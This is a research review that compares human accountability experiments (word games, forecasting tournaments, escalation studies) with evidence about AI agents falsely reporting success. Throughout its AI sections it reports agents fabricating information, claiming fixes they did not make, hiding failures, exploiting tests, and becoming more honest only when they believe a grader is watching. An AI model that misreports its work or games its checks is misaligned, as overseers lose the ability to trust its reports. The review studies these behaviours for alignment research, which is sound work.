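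KnownLieBench shows that a model's situation can greatly change how often it lies, even with no change in training. When the private instructions simply asked for an accurate resolution, none of the commercial and open models with reported results for this condition lied in more than 2.1% of cases. Under pressure to save the company money, several of the same models lied in over 40%. OverclaimBench applied no such pressure, so this can't explain its results, but an agent's instructions could account for some false reports in commercial use.

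### Causes other than reward

Models may have learned to announce success by imitating people. People who describe their work as finished have usually finished it, so human-written reports would teach a model that a report normally describes a success. Evidence from Feng and colleagues' largest model partly supports this. Before any reinforcement learning, it disclosed none of its failures when it wasn't instructed to report them, so a model can fail to disclose without being rewarded for it. Imitation alone explains less well the behavior of the late version of o3, whose honesty changed sharply with its beliefs about the grader.

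Limits on context or effort could also make an agent stop early. Greenblatt often saw Opus 4.5 declare a task finished just before it ran out of context. But Opus 4.6, which has a million-token context window, tended to stop after roughly 500,000 to 700,000 tokens, and every folder in OverclaimBench fitted within the model's context window. A hard limit therefore can't be the whole explanation. Greenblatt suggests that the models may have learned to stop early because training penalised long attempts or cut them off, in which case reward would still be part of the cause. Even then, a limit wouldn't explain why an agent that stopped early didn't say so, and Greenblatt notes that the models never explained that they had rushed.

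An agent may also overclaim because it has lost track of what it did. Greenblatt had an agent run a script to set up new computers. The script printed errors, but the agent reported only that the job was done. When asked later, the agent acknowledged that the script had failed. The information was therefore available to the agent, but it may have overlooked the errors until the question prompted it to look back. OpenAI's monitor is better evidence against simple confusion because it looks for deception in the model's reasoning as well as in its final answer. About 81% of its flags on a test set were correct.

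Confusion is more plausible when several agents share the work. Greenblatt found that agents reviewing another agent's work were sometimes misled by its write-up, even when told to look for the kind of cheating involved. A reviewer that repeats the write-up's claims makes a false report even though it has no failure of its own to hide. One misleading write-up can lead to several false reports in this way, but the original still needs an explanation.

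### How strong the causal evidence is

There is moderately strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a large model's honesty depend on what it believes a grader rewards. In two different tests, Højmark and colleagues changed that belief directly and found a much larger effect late in training than early on. The main weaknesses are that they studied only one training run and that neither test scored an agent's final report on its work.

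The evidence that reward caused deployed models to overclaim is weaker. OpenAI's general explanation, the improvement after it changed the training, and Greenblatt's experience all fit that conclusion. But they also fit the possibility that models learned to announce success before reinforcement learning, and that outcome reward may have only failed to correct the habit. There is too little public evidence on commercial models to tell whether graders were fooled or the relevant cases were missing from training.

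## Process and outcome accountability in human judgment

There is no comparison of copies of the same commercial model trained under different rewards, but psychologists can run a similar experiment with people. They randomly assign participants to be held accountable for either their results or their methods, give everyone the same task, and compare how well they do. These experiments measure the quality of people's judgment, such as whether their predictions come true, but not whether they report their work honestly. The closest measure to overclaiming is calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. Someone who is 90% sure of each prediction in a set but gets only 60% of them right is claiming more than the record supports, though usually in good faith.

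### What participants answer for

To create process accountability, researchers tell participants before they start that they will have to explain or justify how they reached their answers, in writing or in an interview. *Hour of Judgment*, Sluga's doctoral dissertation on these experiments, describes two versions of outcome accountability. In the first, participants have to justify the result itself. Those in a negotiation study, for example, had to write a report defending the deal they had reached. In the second, participants don't have to explain anything. Those in an investment study were told only that their evaluation would depend on how close they came to the best decision.

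When the outcome group doesn't have to explain its decisions, it differs from the process group both in what it is accountable for and in whether it has to give an explanation. In some studies, the two groups' financial incentives also differ. Any of these differences could affect performance, so Sluga warns against assuming that experiments with the same labels test the same thing.

### Commitment to failing investments

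One of the best-known results concerns escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action. Participants choose an investment, receive bad news about it, and then decide how much more to commit. In *Deescalation strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) compared six ways of getting people to stop. They told some participants that they would be evaluated on how effective their decision process was, and others that they would be evaluated on how effective their initial investment had been.

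*Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, by Pala, Vriens and Vennix, summarises an experiment in which people received bad news about an investment and then decided how much more money to commit. People who answered for their process committed less, and people who answered for the outcome committed more. Setting a minimum target in advance also reduced further spending, but listing the advantages and disadvantages of each option did not. The usual explanation is self-justification. Someone who will be judged on the original investment can't abandon it without conceding that it was a mistake. A similar motive might lead a person to hide a failure, but the experiment measured how much money people committed, not what they said about the investment.

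Pala and colleagues ran an experiment of this type in which business students played a supermarket director who had backed a discounting strategy and could invest up to €1 million in it. Students given no help cut their average investment from about €774,000 to €624,000 after hearing that the strategy was failing. Those who also received a diagram of how the business worked cut theirs to €433,000, and a plain list of important factors had a slightly smaller and less certain effect. Neither group that received help had to answer to anyone, so escalation can be reduced without accountability.

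The effect of accountability on escalating commitment may not be reliable. In *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021) wanted to extend Simonson and Staw's findings but could not reproduce them. Their first experiment followed the original materials and procedure as closely as possible, and their second used a stronger accountability instruction and a larger sample. They found no effect of accountability in either experiment.

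Moser, Wolff and Soucek, in *Process Accountability, Information Search, Time*, argue that process accountability reduces escalation by making people search for information more even-handedly, which takes time. A short experiment might therefore miss the effect, but this doesn't explain why a very similar short experiment found it in 1992. Two attempts to replicate the 1992 result failed, including one with a stronger instruction, which is a good reason to put little weight on that result.

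### Calibration

The main evidence on calibration comes from two experiments that Siegel-Jacobs and Yates published in 1996. In tasks of this kind, participants judge other people's attitudes and give a probability that each judgment is right. They are well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the judgments they give a 70% chance are correct. The researchers also measured discrimination, or how well the probabilities separate true statements from false ones. A person who gives every statement a 50% chance of being true, when half of them are, is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination.

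Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) report in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* that process accountability improved calibration in one experiment and discrimination in the other, but didn't improve accuracy in either. It also made participants more likely to consider irrelevant information.

An earlier experiment suggests that the timing of accountability matters. Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, showed participants other people's answers to a personality questionnaire and asked them to predict those people's behaviour. Participants who knew from the start that they would have to justify their predictions predicted more accurately, and with more appropriate confidence, than those who never had to justify them and those who learned of the requirement only after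 reading the answers.

The early warning seems to have changed how people read the evidence. If accountability had only made them state their confidence more cautiously, a late warning should have worked too, since those participants could presumably still have toned down their answers. The experiment compared having to justify a judgment with having no accountability, so it doesn't show whether answering for results would have worked as well.

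Calibration also differs from honest reporting. People can make false reports sincerely because they are badly calibrated, or they can misreport what they know happened. Better calibration might keep an agent from claiming too early that a program works, but it would do less to keep the agent from claiming to have read files it never opened.

### Simple and complex judgments

Even for accuracy, the advantage of process accountability depends on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people estimated a value from several cues. In the simpler tasks, each cue added a fixed amount to the answer, as if each extra bedroom raised a house's price by the same sum. In the more complex tasks, the effect of one cue depended on the others. Process accountability consistently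 produced better judgments than outcome accountability in the simple tasks, but not in the complex ones.

They attribute this to how people solve the two kinds of task. When the cues add up, people do well by working out how much each one matters, and process accountability improves this analysis. When the cues interact, people do better by comparing a new case with remembered ones, and process accountability doesn't change how they do that. Patil and colleagues cite the study as showing that outcome accountability improved performance on the complex tasks, but the study's summary says only that the advantage of process accountability did not extend to those tasks.

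Hoffmann and colleagues did not find the benefit even in a simple task. Their participants learned to estimate how poisonous cartoon bugs were from their legs, antennae, wings and spots. In each of 250 practice rounds, they made an estimate and then saw the correct value. After 20 randomly chosen rounds, people in the justification group had to explain their estimate well enough for someone else to reproduce it. The better another person could reproduce the estimates, the higher the participant's chance of winning a €50 voucher.

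In the first experiment, with 144 participants, the cues multiplied together. The researchers expected justification to reduce accuracy by pushing people away from comparing remembered cases, but accuracy did not change. In the second, with 110 participants, the cues added together, so justification should have helped, but it did not. On new bugs after practice, the results were about eleven times more likely if justification had no effect than if it improved accuracy.

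The bug experiments did not directly replicate the study by de Langhe and colleagues, because their control group had no accountability instruction, whereas the earlier study compared process accountability with outcome accountability. Both findings could be right if outcome accountability worsens judgment and process accountability leaves it roughly unchanged. Hoffmann and colleagues favour this reading but acknowledge that 20 explanations may have been too few to change people's habits. Everyone also earned money for accurate estimates, so even the control group was partly accountable for outcomes.

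Having to explain an estimate slightly lowered participants' confidence in it. Immediately after giving a justification, they expected their estimate to be further from the truth than they did in other rounds. Their estimates were no more accurate overall. Greater doubt improves calibration if a person was overconfident, but worsens it if their confidence was already about right.

### Why answering for methods might help

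Siegel-Jacobs and Yates suggested that answering for results is stressful because results are partly beyond a person's control, and that the stress impairs thinking. People who answer for their methods can feel safe as long as they use a procedure they can defend. There is little evidence for this explanation. Sluga knows of only one study that measured stress, and it found similar levels under process and outcome accountability.

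Siegel-Jacobs and Yates also proposed that process accountability draws attention to how to make a good judgment. They compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player, which adds pressure but gives no advice. Sluga objects that the usual process instruction gives hardly any advice either, because it tells people to justify their method without telling them which methods are good.

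The best-supported explanation is that people think more thoroughly when they expect to explain themselves, but the evidence for this is mixed too. In one eye-tracking study, people under process accountability searched harder for information than people under outcome accountability, whereas Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found no difference in the information people looked up.

Much may also depend on whether people know what their audience thinks. The psychologist Philip Tetlock proposed that people want approval and prefer to get it with little mental effort. If they know the audience's opinion, the easiest way to get approval is to agree with it. If they don't, they have to anticipate a range of objections, which makes their thinking more self-critical. In an early experiment that Sluga describes, participants took positions on controversial issues and wrote down their private thoughts. Their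 positions moved towards the audience's view when they knew it, and their thinking was more complex when they didn't.

Something similar happens when people rate employees. In *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability of Performance Ratings*, 247 undergraduates watched videos of four simulated subordinates, whose true performance the researchers controlled by varying how many good and bad incidents the videos contained. Students who had to justify their ratings in writing rated more accurately when they didn't know what ratings their audience wanted. But when the researchers told students that earlier ratings had been too low, implying that higher ones were wanted, those who had to justify themselves gave higher ratings than those who did not.

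A worker reporting on a finished job usually knows that whoever assigned it hopes to hear that it went well. On Tetlock's account, making the worker answerable for the report could, on its own, encourage good news as easily as accuracy. These studies didn't test this, because their participants judged other people's attitudes or performance and had no failure of their own to report.

### Known rules and signs of respect

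Patil and colleagues argue that uncertainty about the audience may explain much of the advantage process accountability shows in laboratory experiments. In most experiments, people who answer for their methods don't know which methods the evaluator values, so it is safest for them to think carefully and consider several sides. People who answer for outcomes often do know the standard, such as an expert's answer or a statistical model's prediction.

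In many organisations, employees learn in training which procedures their managers approve of. They can then satisfy an evaluator by following those procedures, whether or not they work. Sluga cites a study consistent with this concern, in which people accountable for process were given a specific standard that was wrong for the task. They performed worse than people accountable for outcomes.

Patil and colleagues also suspect that the experiments showed the two groups different degrees of respect. Participants under process accountability often expected an interview about their thinking, which may have made them feel that their views mattered. Several outcome conditions offered only a bonus for the right answer. Small changes in wording can also turn a request into a demand, as when "we ask that you explain" becomes "you will be required to explain". People might have worked harder under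 process accountability because they felt valued. If so, a manager who monitored every step with obvious distrust should not expect the same benefit.

This explanation is plausible but so far speculative. Sluga suggests testing it by having people outside the experiments rate the instructions, for example on how much control they seem to give participants, and checking whether the ratings predict the size of each study's effect. That would require researchers to publish their full instructions.

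### Ten months of forecasting

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang and colleagues, 2017) reports a much larger experiment that used guidelines the participants knew. It took place within a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 people could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They gave probabilities, wrote justifications and could update their forecasts until each question closed.

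In the main experiment, the researchers gave forecasters a 90-minute course in good forecasting practice. It taught them, for example, to start from how often similar events had happened in the past and to review their mistakes. The researchers then randomly assigned the forecasters to be held accountable for accuracy, for the quality of their process, or equally for both. Some worked alone and others in teams of 13.

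The outcome group received accuracy scores based on the Brier rule. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gives the event a probability $q$ scores $2(1-q)^2$ if it happens and $2q^2$ if it doesn't. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. A forecaster who believes the true probability is $p$ therefore expects a score of

$$2\left[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\right],$$

which is lowest when $q=p$. Someone who thinks an event is 60% likely expects a score of 0.48 for saying so and 0.80 for claiming certainty. Exaggerated confidence makes this outcome score worse. A reward based only on whether a refund reached the database has no such safeguard. The tournament is therefore evidence for judging people by results when their stated confidence counts as part of the result.

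The process group received a monthly score out of 100. Half of it depended on behaviours that had correlated with accuracy in the previous three years, including how often people updated their forecasts and how many links they put in their justifications. The forecasters did not know exactly which behaviours counted, which made the score harder to game. The other half came from trained forecasters in a separate group, who rated how useful each justification was and how well it applied what the course taught. Each justification was rated by about eleven people on average.

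| Forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast (lower is better) | Readings of a justification that led the reader to update |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Accuracy and process equally | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

The accuracy column gives the score of each group's average forecast over 135 questions. The outcome and hybrid groups beat the process group by 0.23 and 0.15 standard deviations, respectively. Both differences are statistically reliable but modest. Among individual forecasters, the gap between outcome and process accountability was smaller, at about 0.018 points, and it disappeared on a second measure of error. Individuals in the outcome and hybrid groups did not clearly differ.

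Process accountability may have made people's forecasts more alike, which could explain the larger gap between the group averages. Averaging cancels errors in opposite directions, so it helps less when everyone errs the same way. This is only a possibility, because the two comparisons used somewhat different calculations, but it would fit the worry that known guidelines encourage conformity.

Chang and colleagues expected process accountability to help at first, by steering people away from common mistakes, and outcome accountability to work better later, as forecasters learned what worked. Individuals in the two groups were about equally accurate on early questions, but the outcome group was more accurate on later ones, as expected. Feedback may explain some of this, because the outcome group received accuracy scores about three times a month. The process group learned how questions had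 turned out but got detailed accuracy scores only after the season ended.

Both groups did better than a group with no accountability, whose average forecasts scored 0.41. That comparison is much weaker, because the researchers recruited the control group differently and gave it neither the course nor any feedback. The course probably didn't cause the gap, since a separate group that answered for accuracy without taking it did just as well as those who took it. But the comparison still can't separate the effects of answering to someone and learning one's scores.

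Process accountability did make justifications more persuasive, as the table shows. When readers updated a forecast after reading one, their accuracy improved 85% of the time, and the average improvement was similar whichever group the writer came from. Readers learned more from the process and hybrid groups because those justifications persuaded them more often. People judged on their reasoning have an incentive to explain it clearly, but they may not describe it truthfully. The readers rated how useful the justifications were and did not check whether the writers had really reasoned that way.

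In every group, forecasters who reported using the recommended practices were more accurate, yet the process group, which had the strongest incentive to use them, was the least accurate of the three. One possible reason is that good forecasters choose these practices when they are useful, while people who earn points for them also use them when they are not. The result complicates the design of process scores, though Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one version of each system, and that better guidelines or more detailed feedback might have helped the process group.

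### Ritual compliance and hybrids

Critics of process accountability warn that it can become a ritual, which can happen gradually. Patil and colleagues describe how employees learn standard practices as newcomers, stop questioning them, and keep using them after circumstances have changed. Some may only pretend to comply. For instance, a school administrator could appear to adopt the best teaching methods while nothing changes in the classroom.

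Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, list eight standards that a US directive set for intelligence analysts in 2007. Only one concerns whether their judgments are accurate. Others require analysts to describe the quality of their sources, express uncertainty properly and separate evidence from assumption. Anyone who truly met these standards would be unlikely to overclaim. But Tetlock and Mellers warn that analysts may spend their effort convincing superiors that their methods are rigorous, at the expense of understanding events.

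A good explanation isn't necessarily a sign of good judgment either. Hoffmann and colleagues had raters score participants' explanations from the bug experiments. The explanations mostly mentioned superficial features, and their quality had almost no relation to participants' accuracy, so an evaluator who rewarded the best explanations would not have picked out the most accurate participants.

People judged by outcomes still have an incentive to look good. The food company H. J. Heinz paid division managers bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. Tetlock and Mellers recount how managers produced steady earnings growth by shifting the timing of shipments and paying early for services they had not yet received. Intelligence analysts could similarly improve their accuracy scores by choosing easier questions or arguing that a wrong forecast was merely early.

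Mixing the two systems can offset some of these weaknesses. Some investment firms, for example, limit the risks their staff can take but reward returns within those limits. But mixtures can also fail. Patil and colleagues cite research on teams in which people with competing individual and group goals focused on one and neglected the other. The tournament's hybrid group avoided this. It was nearly as accurate as the outcome group and nearly as persuasive as the process group. Its forecasters received separate scores for accuracy and process, so good marks for explaining a forecast could not hide that it was wrong.

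## Whether people and agents misreport more when judged by results

Forecasts in the tournament were checked against what later happened, so nobody could improve their accuracy score by misreporting a result. In many jobs, though, workers report their own results and their employer has little other evidence. Psychologists have studied this situation by giving people a task, letting them score their own work, and checking their claims secretly or statistically.

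### People who miss a target

Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, gave 154 undergraduates seven one-minute rounds, each with seven letters to make words from. They told one group to do their best. A second group had a goal of nine valid words per round but no payment for reaching it. A third group had the same goal and earned $2 for each round in which they reached it. The goal was hard, since it matched the 90th percentile in an earlier pilot.

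Participants then checked their words against a Scrabble dictionary and ticked a box for each round to say whether they had made at least nine words. They put their workbooks and answer sheets in separate sealed boxes, and the paid group paid themselves from an envelope of dollar bills. The procedure looked completely anonymous, but each participant had received a unique set of letters in a final round, so the researchers could match every answer sheet to its workbook without knowing whose it was.

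| | Do your best | Goal of nine words | Goal of nine words, with pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 | 44 | 53 |
| Overstated their result at least once | 10.5% | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| Missed rounds reported as nine or more words, average per participant | 3% | 8% | 13% |
| Rounds with exactly eight valid words reported as nine or more | 4 of 27 | 10 of 29 | 16 of 33 |

Most of the extra overstatements in the two groups with a goal were probably deliberate. Some participants may have miscounted, but careless counting should also lead people to report fewer words than they made. Overstatements were clearly more common than understatements in the groups with a goal, while the two errors were about equally common in the group without one. Studies of AI agents usually can't establish that a false report was probably deliberate.

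The evidence is stronger for a paid goal than for a goal alone. Schweitzer and colleagues used one-sided tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction. The more usual two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08 for the difference between the unpaid goal and no goal, so that difference could fairly easily be chance. The paid and unpaid groups also didn't differ reliably from each other. *Motivated to disengage*, a later paper on goals and ethics, argues that research has largely assumed people cheat to get the rewards attached to a goal, and that this explanation is incomplete. The unpaid group's results give some support to that argument. However, participants who overstated their results had reported no more commitment to the goal beforehand than those who didn't.

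People were most likely to lie when they had nearly succeeded. Some participants with a goal reported some of their missed rounds honestly and others falsely. They had made an average of 5.00 words in the rounds they reported honestly and 7.46 in the rounds they reported falsely. Schweitzer and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that a small exaggeration is easier to justify to oneself and a near miss is more painful to admit.

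Participants also limited their dishonesty in other ways. Almost 70% of the paid group never overstated a result, although they could apparently have emptied the envelope without anyone finding out. All but one of those who took unearned money first claimed to have earned it. The exception took a single dollar for a round they admitted missing.

The experiment compared people who had a target with people who had none. It did not compare outcome accountability with process accountability, since no participants expected to answer to anyone or had to explain their methods. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that goals may not increase misreporting much where others can see the work and hold someone accountable for it.

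Much of the supporting work comes from the same researchers. *The Dark Side of Goal Setting* (2002), a conference paper by Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, reports eight studies in which participants read about someone's situation and judged how that person would behave. Participants thought people who had missed a goal were more likely to act unethically than people who had met one or were just doing their best. These studies measure what people expect of others, so they don't independently confirm how often people lie. In the review *Goals Gone Wild* (2009), Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues went further, arguing that goal setting causes systematic harm and that its benefits have been overstated.

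The kind of goal may matter as much as having one. *How to Set Goals That Lessen the Temptation to Cheat* (2020) describes an experiment in which 231 students solved anagrams and, in the last round, only had to tick a box beside each one they claimed to have solved. The researchers told one group that the task would evaluate their performance and gave others a different kind of goal. The article presents the choice of goal as a way to keep standards high without encouraging cheating. Comparing kinds of goals comes closer to comparing judgment by results with judgment by methods, but having a goal is not the same as having to answer to someone.

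### One report or twenty

*One-by-One or All-at-Once?* (2016) tested whether employers can reduce lying about results by asking for more frequent and detailed reports, even when nobody checks them. In a laboratory in Cologne, 96 participants thought of an answer to each trivia question, revealed the correct one, and reported whether they had been right. They answered 20 questions without pay and then another 20 at €0.20 per reported success. The researchers couldn't check the answers participants had thought of, but trivia knowledge shouldn't improve between rounds, so they treated any rise in the average number of reported successes as cheating.

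One group saw the 20 questions one at a time and reported after each, while the other saw them all in a list and submitted it at the end. Reported successes rose 10.7% in the one-at-a-time group, from 14.06 to 15.57, and 3.6% in the list group, from 14.65 to 15.18. The researchers attribute the difference to lie aversion, the tendency to avoid lies one can't easily justify. On this view, people are more comfortable telling several small lies than one large one, so detailed reporting gives them more opportunities to cheat in ways they can accept.

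This result is fragile. The main test of whether the groups differed gave a p-value of 0.051, although another test gave 0.032. The one-at-a-time group started 0.59 points lower in the unpaid round, which accounts for more than half of the difference between the two increases. In the paid round, the groups' averages differed by only 0.39 points. The list group also had to answer yes or no to every question, so its members never had the option of telling one large lie about a total. They could see their answers together and change them before submitting, which might have encouraged restraint for other reasons.

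A safer conclusion is that asking for more detail doesn't by itself make reports more honest. In a survey for the same paper, 77% of responses predicted equal inflation under the two ways of reporting. Employers who expect detailed reports to improve honesty may be thinking of the checks that detail makes possible, but this experiment had no such checks.

### An agent with a supervisor

Researchers can run similar experiments on an AI agent by changing only what they tell it. These experiments resemble the human ones more closely than training studies do, because the agent learns about its situation before it acts and its underlying model doesn't change.

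In *LH-DECEPTION*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated an employee reporting to a manager. One language model, the performer, worked through 14 connected consulting tasks for a startup, such as analysing user research and planning a launch. Another model, the supervisor, gave feedback and decided whether the work on each task was good enough, with up to three attempts per task. The supervisor also kept running scores for trust in the performer, satisfaction with the work and comfort with the relationship. After the project, a third model read the complete history and marked deceptive exchanges.

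Random events made honesty harder. At low pressure, for example, part of a survey dataset might be missing, while at the highest level all the primary research results might be lost. The researchers ran each of 11 models 20 times. The share of exchanges marked deceptive ranged from 21.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79.3% for a March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3. Most of the deception was made-up information, and a smaller part was withholding information or being evasive.

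One case closely resembles an overclaim. The supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to give the round number when it cited a document. The model kept citing documents incorrectly but said it had "internalized the requirements for sentence-level traceability". An evaluator who read only that message would think the model had fixed the problem.

In two models that Xu, Zhang and colleagues examined more closely, deception became more common as pressure rose from low to high. But at the highest level, GPT-4o became less deceptive and often explicitly mentioned being honest and reliable. The events used to apply pressure may have prompted some of this honesty. In one, investors threatened to withdraw $500,000 unless they received a report within two weeks, but the same message warned that rushed analysis would produce unreliable data.

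Every run had a supervisor, so the experiment can't show whether answering to one made the agents more deceptive. The models that deceived more also earned less trust and satisfaction from the supervisor, the opposite of what one would expect if deception were an effective way to please it. This may be because weaker models did worse work, which both lost them the supervisor's trust and gave them more failures to hide. The agents' deception could still be a habit that worked on less attentive graders in training, but this experiment doesn't test that.

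### The same task with and without an inducement

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DECEPEVAL*, made a more direct comparison. They wrote 1,532 pairs of tasks in which the facts, files and tools were the same but one version added a reason to deceive. The reasons came in four kinds, based on theories of human fraud:

- Under pressure, failure has a cost. For example, an editor warns the agent that missing a deadline may lead to its replacement.
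- An incentive offers a benefit for looking successful, such as a better ranking.
- An opportunity makes deception harder to detect, as when a system checks only that attachments are present and trusts the agent's account of its review.
- A conflict sets honesty against another demand, such as an instruction to preserve an earlier conclusion without reopening the review.

The tasks covered tool use, coding, and long projects in which new facts required the agent to correct its earlier work. In some tool-use tasks, the researchers made a tool fail with a clear error message and checked whether the agent reported the failure. They used Claude Fable 5 to judge whether each response misrepresented facts available to the agent. Its verdicts matched the combined verdicts of human reviewers in 97 of 100 sampled cases.

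The table gives averages across nine models, including Claude Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6. The neutral averages are calculated from the individual models' rates.

| Kind of task | Neutral version | Version with a reason to deceive | Range across models with a reason to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting the result | 9.8% | 51.3% | 27.1–80.6% |
| Coding | 9.7% | 37.3% | 10.7–68.1% |
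| Long projects | 31.3% | 87.0% | 47.8–99.6% |

Deception increased under pressure in every model and every kind of task, but the size of the increase varied by model. A model that rarely deceived under neutral conditions could still deceive often under pressure. On long projects, Grok 4.5's deception rate rose from 3.1% to 99.6%, while Claude Opus 5's rose from 58.3% to 83.3%.

These figures are good evidence that instructions can make false reports much more common without further training. They are weaker evidence about the effect of being judged by results, because an agent told to preserve an old conclusion may mislead people just to follow its instructions, whether or not it expects to be judged. A person given the same order might do the same.

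In Xu, Yu and colleagues' tool-use tasks, incentives produced the most deception in eight of the nine models, and pressure produced the least in seven. Opportunities also increased deception in every model, so even a description of weak checking can change what an agent reports. This agrees with Schweitzer and colleagues' suggestion that visibility limits misreporting in people.

The lower average in coding suggests the same thing, because agents could run tests that exposed some false claims. Advani similarly found that false success was rarest in telecom tasks, where the customer could check the result. But Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 were more deceptive in coding than in tool use when they had a reason to deceive. The coding tasks also measured different behaviour, such as exploiting the tests, so the averages don't isolate the effect of an independent check.

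In a separate test of Opus 5, adding more reasons to deceive eventually made the model deceive less. The researchers started with tool-use tasks that contained an incentive, then added pressure, conflict and opportunity one at a time. Deception fell from 58.7% with one condition to 19.3% with all four, while refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. The model often gave safety warnings, which suggests that it recognised an obvious attempt to manipulate it. If so, experiments that use dramatic threats may underestimate misreporting in ordinary work, where the incentive is less obvious.

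### When a named engineer will check the code

Du (2026), in *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?*, gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, identical programming tasks but varied the description of their purpose, including who would use and check the work. The experiment took place in November 2026, after developers had claimed on social media that Claude sabotaged machine-learning research. Zafar (2026), in *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked*, describes an expanded version with 855 sessions and four conditions.

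In the plain condition, the agent received only the task. In the other three, it also learned that its code would become training data for a new model. In one of these three, it learned too that no human would review the code, and in another that a staff engineer would review every line and sign off by name. The task in some sessions was to write faster code for graphics processors, and in others to find a bug in a program that trains a small language model.

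With a 60-minute limit, about nine in ten of the graphics programs passed in every condition. Sessions in which the agent believed no human would review its code lasted 25% longer than the plain ones and used 22% more turns. Sessions with the named reviewer were slightly shorter than the plain ones, but the difference was not reliable. Claude Code fixed the planted bug in all 162 sessions of the other task. In an earlier run with a 20-minute limit, the pass rate was 25% lower in the unreviewed condition, but the difference was smaller and inconclusive in the larger run.

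Sessions were longer without a reviewer, which someone who expects an unsupervised employee to cut corners would not have predicted. Du suggests that the agent may have spent more time checking its work, but the cause is unknown. A language model may not respond to the words "no human will review" the way a person responds to being left alone.

The experiment found no effect on reporting because it didn't measure reporting. As Zafar emphasises, the grading program compiled and ran the code, regardless of what the agent said about it. The agent also failed so few tasks that it had little opportunity to misreport a failure. Running the same two conditions on tasks that agents usually fail, and comparing each final report with the transcript of that run, would be much more informative.

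### Other differences between agents and people

Research on other kinds of misconduct also suggests that agents may not respond to pressure as people do. *GAIN* (2026) asked people and language models to choose between following a rule, breaking it to achieve a goal, and referring the decision to someone else. When breaking the rule offered a personal benefit, the share of people who broke it rose from 10.9% to 20.1%. Leading models such as GPT-5 broke it in only 0.6% to 4.0% of cases, and even models that initially broke rules more often did so less when offered a personal benefit.

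This seems to contradict the strong effect of incentives in DecepEval, probably because the incentives differ. In GAIN, the benefit was personal, and taking it would look selfish. DecepEval's incentives included rankings and evaluation scores, which are closer to what models learn to pursue in training. If so, offering an agent money is a poor way to reproduce the paid condition of the word game, and telling it how a grader will score its work would be better.

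*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) found similar differences in simulated audits. Its agents showed the opposite of the classic human pattern for three of the four kinds of social pressure tested, although one of those comparisons involved somewhat different concepts. Agents gave way, as people do, when a superior challenged them without giving evidence. But people tend to do so by approving the accounts, whereas GPT-6 models and Claude Opus moved only towards more cautious estimates.

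Telling agents that they are responsible for results can even improve their behaviour. In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026), agents misbehaved in 70.3% of cases when they had an explicit goal. This fell to 57.6% when the researchers told them they were responsible for the outcome. The rate was lower still, at 44.2%, when the goal was left implicit, but it rose to 98.7% when agents were told to judge actions by their overall benefit. The effect of an explicit goal resembles the word game result, but the effect of responsibility suggests that mentioning outcomes doesn't always pressure agents to cheat. The study measured misaligned actions in general, so it doesn't show how accurately the agents reported their work.

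A small experiment on confidence comes closer to testing how models report. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) gave the model GPT-OSS-20B calculation problems and told it that it would earn praise either for expressing doubt when uncertain or for confident, concise answers. The model gave eight confident wrong answers when promised praise for confidence and four when promised praise for caution. Each condition had only 24 runs at each of two reasoning levels, so the difference could easily be chance, though it is in the direction one would expect if models adapt their claims to what an evaluator prefers.

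### Expecting a judgment or learning from it

Even with no practice at lying, a student who has made eight words in the word game can imagine ticking the box for nine, feel tempted or ashamed, and decide whether to do it. GRPO can reinforce false claims that score well without the model anticipating anything, but it can't reinforce a false claim that the model never makes, however tempting a person would find it.

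Experiments with instructions resemble the human experiments in telling the agent, before it acts, that it may be judged. But the judgment has no real consequences for the agent, whereas students in the word game kept real dollars. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) acknowledges this limitation, since its own pressure consisted of text such as claims of urgency. These experiments have almost nothing in common with training, where a reward changes the model. A threat in a prompt doesn't change the model, so its effect depends on what the model has already learned to do when it reads such a threat.

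Training can nevertheless produce something that works like anticipation. In experiments by Højmark and colleagues, whether a late version of o3 kept its promises depended heavily on what it believed its grader rewarded. This sensitivity is enough to make some findings about how people respond to an audience relevant, even if the model felt no apprehension.

A worker who reports every week also learns from experience. If a manager accepts three false progress reports without question, the worker may send a fourth without much thought. This is a better human comparison for reinforcement learning than the word game, which lasted about an hour. Neither the word game nor the trivia experiment gave participants any sign of whether their false claims had been accepted, so both tested how people respond to temptation, not whether they learn to misreport because it repeatedly works.

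### Which human findings give predictions for agents

Some findings are still useful for designing tests, if the prediction is based on how an agent learns and not on the assumption that it shares a person's motives. The table separates findings that can be used to predict an effect of training from those that only suggest an experiment with instructions.

| Finding about people | Test for a trained agent | Does the human explanation transfer? |
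|---|---|---|
| A paid target increases false claims when nobody seems to check | Train copies of one model with rewards for claimed or verified success, then compare their reports after failures | Partly. The reward can have this effect without temptation |
| People give a known audience what it wants | Tell the agent that its evaluator prefers good news, accuracy or neither | Yes, if training has made the agent sensitive to evaluators |
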